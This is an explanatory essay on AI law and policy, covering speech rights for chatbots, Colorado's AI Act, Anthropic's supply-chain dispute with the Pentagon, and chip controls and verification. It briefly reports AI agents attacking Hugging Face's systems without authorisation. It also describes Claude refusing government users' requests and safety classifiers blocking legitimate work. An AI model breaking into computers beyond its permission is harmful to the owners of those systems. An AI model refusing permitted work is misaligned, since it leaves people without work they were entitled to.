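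In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. The judge in the Character Technologies case relied on that question in doubting that a chatbot's words were speech. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. He also cites a 1995 ruling that allowed the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude a gay group, although they had let almost everyone else march without editing their messages.

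The parade ruling helps developers because it shows that an editor need not control every word. But the organisers knew which groups were marching, and Pollock could look at a canvas before selling it. The argument is strongest for choices closest to ordinary editing, such as a written instruction that Grok should be blunt about politics, or a decision that a model should not produce racist jokes. It is weaker for most of the training text, much of which no employee has read.

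### Opinions, instructions and actions

Even if developers are editors, the protection they get depends on what the state demands. Suppose that Congress considers three requirements for Heron, the imaginary model:

- When users ask about immigration, Heron must say that it benefits the economy.
- Heron must refuse to explain how to break into a hospital's network.
- When Heron works as an agent, it must not enter computers that its user has no permission to enter.

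The immigration requirement would almost certainly fail because it dictates a viewpoint on a contested matter, which the First Amendment forbids most firmly. Requiring the opposite answer, or requiring Heron to give both sides equal space, would not solve the problem. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

The speech objection hardly applies to the rule about entering computers. An agent breaks into a network by sending text commands, but that doesn't make the break-in protected speech, just as using text doesn't protect a forged cheque or a ransom note. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not communicating anything to the company. A law requiring developers to keep their agents within authorised limits would restrict what the agents did to other people's property, regardless of any opinions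 they expressed. Barthold accepts that states may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity.

The rule about hospital networks is harder to classify, because Heron would provide the information and someone else would commit the crime. Courts have sometimes treated instructions as assistance. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for hired killers, which the murderer had followed. But the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. AI developers have no such intent, and a security engineer may ask a model the same question as a criminal.

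A judge might therefore apply strict scrutiny to the hospital rule, because the rule depends on what Heron's answer is about. The rule could still survive if it covered only detailed help with serious attacks. A duty to refuse anything "harmful" would be much more vulnerable. Companies would probably enforce such a duty with broad filters, and Anthropic's experience with Fable's new classifier shows that filters also block legitimate work.

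Critics have reason to watch how legislators use the word "conduct". Barthold objects to bills that would give chatbot companies a general "duty of care", because a company whose product is text can meet it only by censoring that text. He points out that conservatives called social media moderation conduct when they wanted to regulate it, and that progressives did the same with designing a website for a gay wedding. The Supreme Court treated both as speech. His warning applies better to a duty to prevent emotional harm than to a duty to keep an AI agent out of a stranger's computer.

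Minnesota is defending a law that falls between these examples. It forbids "nudification", in which AI adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, each violation can cost $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech based on content and is too broad. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The speech question remains open, but the state has a strong interest in protecting the people in the pictures, who may not have consented.

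### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law, which the governor signed in May 2024, is the best-known case where the two sides disagree about whether a rule governs opinions or actions. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, explains that it required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Companies also had to assess and disclose risks, and the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation.

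Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 100 men and 100 women for a job, and it recommends 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign of discrimination, so the employer would have to look for a cause. The model might be penalising gaps in employment that have nothing to do with the work.

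Supporters of the Act can defend it as an ordinary anti-discrimination rule. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her sex breaks the law whether he uses a model, a spreadsheet or his own judgement. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech. Barthold agrees that a state may forbid people from using a language model to discriminate in hiring.

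xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its main claim was that the Act would force it to change Grok's training, instructions and answers to suit the state's opinions. Jacobs, in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law*, quotes its complaint that Grok would have to "promote the state's ideological views", particularly on racial justice. The company pointed to an exemption in the Act's definition of discrimination, which allowed different treatment intended to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. In xAI's view, the state had taken a side.

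The exemption is good evidence for xAI's separate claim that the Act treated people unequally, but weaker evidence that Colorado was dictating Grok's opinions, because it concerned whom a business could favour and not what Grok could say about the practice. The speech claim would be stronger if the duty of care made xAI alter Grok's answers to everyone in case some employer used them to choose staff. President Trump made a related objection in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which said that Colorado's Act "may even force AI models to produce false results". That could happen in the hiring example if the 50 men and 30 women were the best candidates and the employer adjusted the numbers anyway.

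Libertarians also object to the Act's reach, an example of the patchwork that Cato's Londoño criticises. xAI, a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, trains one Grok for the whole country, so a change made to satisfy Colorado could affect users in Texas. xAI argued that the Constitution forbids a state to regulate commerce elsewhere in this way. This argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the pigs lived in other states. A developer could also limit the change to the version it sells to employers.

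No court has decided between these arguments, and Colorado has replaced the law that xAI challenged. The governor had signed the original law with reservations, and several leading Colorado Democrats had pressed for a delay. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that SB 26-189 replaced it on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new statute's rules for 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended while xAI's lawsuit continued. How much of the suit survives will depend on how far the new statute and its rules still require developers to change their models.

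### The order against "woke AI"

Republicans have put pressure on developers too. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and cited the Gemini pictures. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

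The order's idea of neutrality is contested, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. Congress could not impose that standard on every chatbot. But Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it applies only to models the government buys, and the government may choose what it says, including through products that others make for it. This argument fits a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions on an agency's website better than an assistant that helps an employee summarise a report.

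Training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company might prefer to make its only model acceptable to the government. Private users would then get the government's version too. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require charities to adopt its policy against prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS, because the condition governed what they said outside the programme. A developer could cite that ruling if an agency demanded changes to the model the developer sells to everyone else. It would have little basis for objecting if the agency's demand could be met by adding a written instruction to the government's copy alone.

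The administration has also targeted state rules it considers ideological. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal of July 2026 named Colorado's Act, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A much larger dispute, over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models, also involved the government's power as a buyer. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always forbade two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that work without human control.

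That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides argued their case in public.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

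The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal notices, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, were narrower. They excluded Claude from certain Pentagon purchases under two statutes, sections 3252 and 4713.

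Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Its lawsuit in California covered section 3252 and the two announcements, while its petition to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, covered section 4713. In California, the Cato Institute and EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein supported the company in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Rozenshtein had argued that publishing weights is not generally protected speech, but a retaliation claim does not depend on that question.

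### What the two courts decided

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Government action reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements; designation under section 3252 | Designation under section 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
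| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something serious enough to deter others from speaking, and that the speech was a cause of the government's action. The government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, so the dispute was about whether that advocacy caused the government's action.

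Lin identified the cause from the government's own statements. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among other reasons. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

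The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling the company a security risk. Second, government lawyers now said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk.

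Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage, did not cover a supplier openly insisting on its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

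Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the same events differently in the part of his opinion that Reason reproduces. The Pentagon kept giving Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon also went on negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", and that Hegseth's insults did not change this.

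The timing doesn't show which judge is right, because Amodei's public refusal and the failure of the talks came within a day of each other. Michael's memo partly supports each judge, since he complained about the contract terms before he complained about the press. Lin has the better explanation for the widest measures, because a disagreement over weapons can explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the Treasury had to, or why a contractor could not use Claude in an unrelated business. Katsas did not have to explain those measures, because his case was about the Pentagon's narrower designation.

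The majority's reading of section 4713 may matter more to other developers than its ruling on speech. The statute covers the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the developer's motive. Katsas worried that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. His evidence included earlier refusals of requests from government users. Lin had described one such case. A health agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

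Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

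On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

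In the meantime, contractors must keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the section 4713 order covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that a single government win was enough to create that risk for contractors. The California injunction still protects Anthropic from the broader bans.

### Buying a model and governing one

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The two statutes are worded differently, so each court could be right about what its statute covers. The judges disagree about the government's motive, but they were reviewing different measures. Lin's ruling does not bind other courts, while the D.C. Circuit's binds federal trial judges in Washington unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

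Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon on this ground. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty armed forces face when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product. Most libertarians can accept the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, since a buyer's freedom to refuse is part of freedom of trade.

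Lin treated Hegseth's announcement as an exercise of the state's power over the public, not as a purchasing decision, because it told other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Similarly, a school board does not censor a publisher by rejecting its textbook, but it would come much closer to censorship if it told every printer in the state to stop working for the publisher. Lin also cited evidence that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm.

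The section 4713 designation is harder to classify. The Pentagon is entitled to choose the software in its own systems, including the parts that contractors supply. But a contractor that uses one model throughout its business may drop Claude to avoid using it in Pentagon work by mistake, so the exclusion can spread beyond the Pentagon's purchases. National Law Review warns that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer hoping for military contracts therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests, although no law requires it to.

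The litigation therefore leaves open whether Congress could require all developers to remove such refusals, or to add them. A court would have come closer to that question if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. An order to supply the existing Claude without contractual limits would have resembled a forced sale, but an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing would have tested Barthold's theory directly, because the government would have been telling a developer how to shape its model.

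## Does chip control require mass surveillance?

Officials can test a public chatbot by typing questions into it, but to enforce a limit on computing they need information about other people's machines. Adam Thierer warned in TIME that licensing would require "Orwellian" surveillance. How much surveillance a rule would require depends on whether it covers where chips are, how much they compute, or what they compute.

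### Where, how much and what

A rule about where chips are requires a list of owners and addresses, updated when the chips move. The list identifies companies, not the people who use their services. For example, an export official would know that a building in Malaysia contains 5,000 chips, but would learn nothing about the patients whose scans a hospital analyses on them.

Enforcing a rule about how much computing chips do requires measuring their activity. Officials could estimate it from a site's electricity use, or make companies report how many chips they ran and for how long. These figures could reveal business secrets, since a long period of heavy activity may mean that a company is training a new model. They would identify customers only if cloud companies had to name them in the reports, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreigners training large models.

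Chip rules are intrusive when they govern what the chips compute. Suppose a company may use its 50,000 chips to answer customers' questions but not to train a more capable model. Either job can keep the chips busy all day, so an electricity meter may not show which one is running. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking AI agreements between rival countries, treats total compute as too coarse a measure for this reason. Inspectors would need evidence of the calculations themselves, which for a chatbot include customers' words.

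| What officials must know | What it reveals about users | Proposals that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Nothing, unless the user owns the chips | Chip Security Act; chip registries |
| How much they compute | Which customers run very large jobs, if reports name them | Licences above a compute threshold; reports on cloud customers |
| What they compute | Possibly their questions and the answers | Plan A's ceiling on AI capabilities |

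Almost every chip control that is law, or close to it, goes no further than the first two rows of the table. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, for example, depends on how much capacity a company rents and who its parent company is. Plan A needs the third row because Washington and Beijing would limit what AI can do, and they could not check those limits by counting chips.

### Location checks and off switches

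Officials could get some of this information from the chips. The United Nations brief calls controls built into AI hardware "hardware-enabled mechanisms", and a location check is among the simplest. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A late reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because networks are often slow. As long as nobody has extracted the key, the check reveals the chip's approximate location but not what it is computing.

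Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, attacked built-in controls in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any hidden way into a chip. He accepted that people like being able to find or wipe a lost phone, but said that they control those features themselves. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can switch off. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors a few days before the post. Nvidia now makes some foreign customers install location-reporting software, so its objection is more convincing against off switches than against location checks.

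Reber cited the Clipper chip, the American government's telephone encryption chip of 1993. Each Clipper chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data from which investigators holding both halves could recover the key to that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid block. Matt Blaze found that the receiving chip tested the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 values, so a caller could try forged blocks until one passed, usually within an hour. The chips would then encrypt the call as usual, but investigators could not recover the key.

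Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, objected to Clipper mainly because the state would have held the keys to private conversations. That objection hardly applies to a location check. An off switch would not let anyone read conversations either, but it could have a flaw like Clipper's. It would also be harder to avoid, because Clipper was voluntary, whereas under Plan A every legal AI chip would eventually have a switch.

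### Can officials ignore home computers?

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that officials could leave phones and laptops alone because the largest decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and a frontier run would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander takes the second figure from Plan A but gives no source for the first. The 0.1 per cent figure matches the finding in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

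The main obstacle is the internet connection. In ordinary training, the machines exchange corrections to all the weights after every batch of text. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. To reduce this traffic, researchers now have each machine process many batches between exchanges and send only the largest corrections, in rounded form.

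Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run so far, by their account. Their method reduced the data that participants had to send by a factor of more than 146. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

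Epoch AI's comparison implies that Grok 4 took very roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a thousand times as many, so Alexander's figure of 0.1 per cent is about right. The share would be smaller compared with any newer model that used more compute. He is also right that such runs have relied on AI chips. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which few people have at home.

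Another training run came much closer to using home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each machine held one section of the model and passed its results to a machine holding the next. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same raw computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a centralised H100 system. This loss of about a third is modest, whereas Alexander argues that delays and limited memory make small chips "far less useful" than their raw power suggests.

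By the same rule of thumb, this run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 3,900 times larger. If the method worked equally well at that scale, which nobody has shown, it would take about 1.3 million similar machines 40 days. Plan A's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers would mean hundreds of millions of devices. Both estimates can be right, because most phones are much weaker than a gaming computer and Plan A may assume a larger run. But a volunteer network would recruit the gaming computers first, so Plan A's percentage makes the task look harder than it is.

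Alexander replies that nobody could enlist so many devices secretly. This is persuasive about a hostile government, but volunteers doing something legal don't need secrecy. Folding@home openly recruited people to lend their computers for protein simulations. According to Epoch AI, at peak capacity it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

Even if volunteers reached a legal threshold, officials would not have to inspect people's homes. In the Agora run, the organisers admitted machines through a single program, and the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their corrections through a commercial storage service. An order to an organiser or a storage company would be much simpler than a million searches, though later networks may not have such central points.

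Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because organisers would struggle to gather enough hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies also spread training over several sites. Those sites are still easy to find because they are large data centres joined by dedicated cables.

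### How a fixed threshold ages

A rule could also come to cover home computers, because training needs less compute each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, and halving every five months would be more than a fivefold fall each year. Ho and other colleagues estimated a faster fall in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put scores from many tests on one scale. A sixfold fall each year is therefore a reasonable fast case.

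If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Three years from now:

- at threefold a year, 10²⁶ / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- at sixfold a year, 10²⁶ / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations

A training run at the 10²⁶ threshold needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days today. In three years, matching it would take about 1,200 chips at the slower rate, which would still take up part of a data centre. At the faster rate it would take about 150, or 19 servers with eight chips each, which a well-funded university department could own. The volunteer project Covenant-72B used slightly more chips than that, so a project of its size could then train a model that needs a licence today under a rule set at that threshold.

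To keep control of the same abilities, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by 27 or 216 within three years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. Dividing by 27 would bring in many more companies, while dividing by 216 would bring in universities, small firms and volunteer networks, and officials would need far more information about who was computing what. The figure of 216 may exaggerate the problem for small runs, because Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the gains appear mainly at large scale.

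Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ operations would cause a different problem, because the rule would cover a growing number of models while missing more of the abilities that worried its drafters. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have exceeded the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Hardware is also getting cheaper. If prices keep falling at Alexander's figure of 30 per cent a year, the computing power of a $40,000 H100 will cost about $1,600 after nine years, the price of a gaming card. One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, already wanted AI chips for home use and was put off only by the price. Plan A's fallback of redesigning consumer chips would not require watching owners, but it would stop some of them from doing harmless things.

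In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander acknowledges that the whole approach has a limit, because once a dangerous AI can be trained on "academic-grade hardware", neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks stopping technology from getting that far might take measures that look authoritarian, so he wants the deal to achieve its purpose before then, within a few decades.

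A few decades may be optimistic. Suppose the first dangerous system would take 10²⁹ operations to train today, a thousand times the threshold. The number of operations needed would fall to 4.6 × 10²³ in about 11 years at the slower rate and 7 years at the faster one. Plan A would slow some research, but it would also make companies publish their algorithms, so anyone training a model below the threshold would learn the newest methods. Its supporters accept this because openness keeps one company from getting far ahead.

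### Who could read the conversations?

The privacy of chatbot users is a separate question from the privacy of chip owners. Alexander argues that Plan A would give chatbot users more privacy because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, so providers would keep no record of what users ask and receive. He thinks people who fear surveillance overlook how much companies already do. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it.

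A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, reads Plan A quite differently. By this reading, nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments had taps on the optical cables, and officials could get at users' conversations in readable form. The critic says that the plan sets worldwide caps on each kind of use:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer use with zero data retention
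- 100 million for use with "probabilistic" zero data retention
- 100 billion for use with no such protection

The first cap allows one chip for every 80,000 people, and the first two caps together equal about 0.1 per cent of the third. The second cap is still large by present standards, since Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025. Someone who wanted no more AI than people use now might find enough private capacity, but someone who ran a business or a political campaign with the help of 2035's AI would probably have to use monitored capacity.

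If the critic is right, Alexander's claim about consumer AI needs qualifying, because his accounts of the plan mention zero data retention but none of these caps. One of the plan's creators replied to the critic without disputing the numbers, saying that the plan would still work with "a much larger fraction" of use under zero data retention, and even without the ban on new open-weight models. This implies that the protected share is small, as the critic says, and that the creators do not regard the caps as essential.

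The critic's other point, which is harder to answer, is that Plan A has an elaborate system to keep either government from cheating on the limits but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy. Washington and Beijing could agree to drop zero data retention and keep everything else. The creator conceded that governments might do this, but said every rival plan carries the same risk. He argued that Plan A would at least leave more companies and countries with frontier AI and let the public see more of what they did. Other defenders expect companies to compete on privacy once they can no longer compete on ability.

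Those replies compare Plan A with other futures, and they may be right about a future in which one government works closely with one dominant company. But the plan would still add a danger of its own. American officials who want someone's chatbot conversations now usually have to get them from the company with a subpoena or a warrant, and they can get only what the company has kept. A tap on the cable could capture conversations that nobody had stored. The ban on new open-weight models would also gradually remove the option of running an up-to-date model on one's own machine.

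### Checking the work without reading it

Engineers are trying to design taps that would not let inspectors read anything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one scheme, in which a "prover" runs the data centre and a "verifier", such as a foreign government, checks it:

1. Devices on the cables copy the data passing between machines.
2. They turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data changes and from which nobody can work out the original.
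3. The verifier receives the signed hashes. The prover keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to put the matching data into a sealed computer that both sides have inspected.
5. The sealed computer repeats the calculation and reports only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the data centre ran the code it had declared.

A prover who altered the data afterwards would produce different hashes. Random sampling makes a large violation hard to hide. If 1 per cent of the pieces came from forbidden work and the verifier checked 500, the chance of missing all of it would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

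The scheme conflicts with zero data retention, however, because the prover has to keep the data in case the verifier asks for it. If a provider erases a conversation, nobody can check later whether it was a conversation or part of a forbidden training run. This is probably why Plan A would cap zero data retention. Computing has to leave enough of a record for spot checks unless the amount is too small to matter.

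The hardware for the taps looks affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, and that taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million for the external taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo puts the cost of the initial hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions of dollars.

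No one has shown that the whole system works. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design for a device that would also stop a prover from smuggling out results in the timing of signals or the labels on data packets, but engineers have not yet built a demonstration model. Cankaya thinks inspectors would have to phase in the taps inside a data centre and sample the traffic, because there is too much to capture in full. Cankaya also calls for first demonstrations and pilot projects. IFP, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, recommends that the government coordinate the building of one fully verifiable data centre.

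Forecasts of when the technology will be ready are fairly similar. Alexander says one to two years, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that checking data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. The initiative's estimate deserves more weight because it deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. A government that signed a deal before the technology was ready would have to rely on cruder methods, such as human inspectors with wide access or a simple ban on certain work.

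Even a finished system would protect users only from the foreign government. It is designed to stop a foreign verifier from learning a company's secrets, and the hashes and the sealed computer do that. But the company would hold a readable copy of the data that passed through its machines, and its own government could order it to hand over that copy. Only domestic law could prevent this, and only if courts were willing to enforce it against officials who claim that national security is at stake.

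## Are chip export controls worth the lost trade?

The chip controls already in force are export rules, which reveal little about anyone's conversations. Their main cost is lost trade, because they stop American companies from selling chips that foreign companies want. Supporters think the United States should bear that cost to keep computing power from China's military and its leading AI developers.

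### The case for selling

Suppose Nvidia can make a chip for $10,000 and a Chinese company would pay up to $35,000 for it. If they agree on $30,000, Nvidia gains $20,000 and the buyer gains $5,000, but a ban on the sale prevents both gains.

Free traders add that lost sales can weaken the seller. In The Daily Economy's *The National-Security Exception to Free Trade Is Real. So Are Its Tradeoffs*, the economist Donald Boudreaux suggests that a larger market might let Nvidia make chips more efficiently, which would also help American defence. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), the technology-policy think tank ITIF accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

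A buyer who can't get American chips also has a reason to pay someone else to develop alternatives. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that each new American restriction strengthens China's commitment to making its own chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, holds a similar view: "Winning the AI race = market share." AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes this statement and argues against it.

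Other countries can retaliate against export controls. Adam Smith described in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) how France imposed high tariffs in 1667, the Dutch banned French wine in 1671, and the two countries went to war the next year, which he attributed partly to the trade dispute. China can retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony. It banned their export to the United States and later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to end in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. After Washington tightened its chip rules that month, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

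Finally, a government that can forbid a sale can charge for permission, in money or in political concessions.

### Smith's exception

Smith allowed an exception to free trade for defence. He approved of the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of Britain's trade for ships with British owners and mostly British crews, because Britain's defence depended on its sailors and ships and because the Acts weakened the Dutch navy. He admitted that the Acts made Britain poorer, since with fewer foreign traders it bought at higher prices and sold at lower ones, but he wrote that defence was "of much more importance than opulence". Boudreaux notes that one scholar doubts Smith meant this, but says that most free traders today accept the exception.

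Like the sailors in Adam Smith's defence of the Navigation Acts, AI chips can serve either business or war, and Smith praised the aim of weakening a rival. But the Acts gave British shipowners more business, whereas an export ban takes customers away from the American industry that officials want to keep ahead. The ban therefore fits Smith's defence exception to free trade only if it sets back the rival's military power more than America's own.

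Boudreaux tries to apply this test to the H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington agreed in December 2025 to let China buy. He reports the argument of the Wall Street Journal's editors, who feared that the chips would help Beijing dominate in biotechnology, quantum computing and military power. Nvidia and the White House replied that selling them would keep China dependent on foreign chips and slow the development of its own. Boudreaux says he has no idea which side is right.

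### Four years of changing rules

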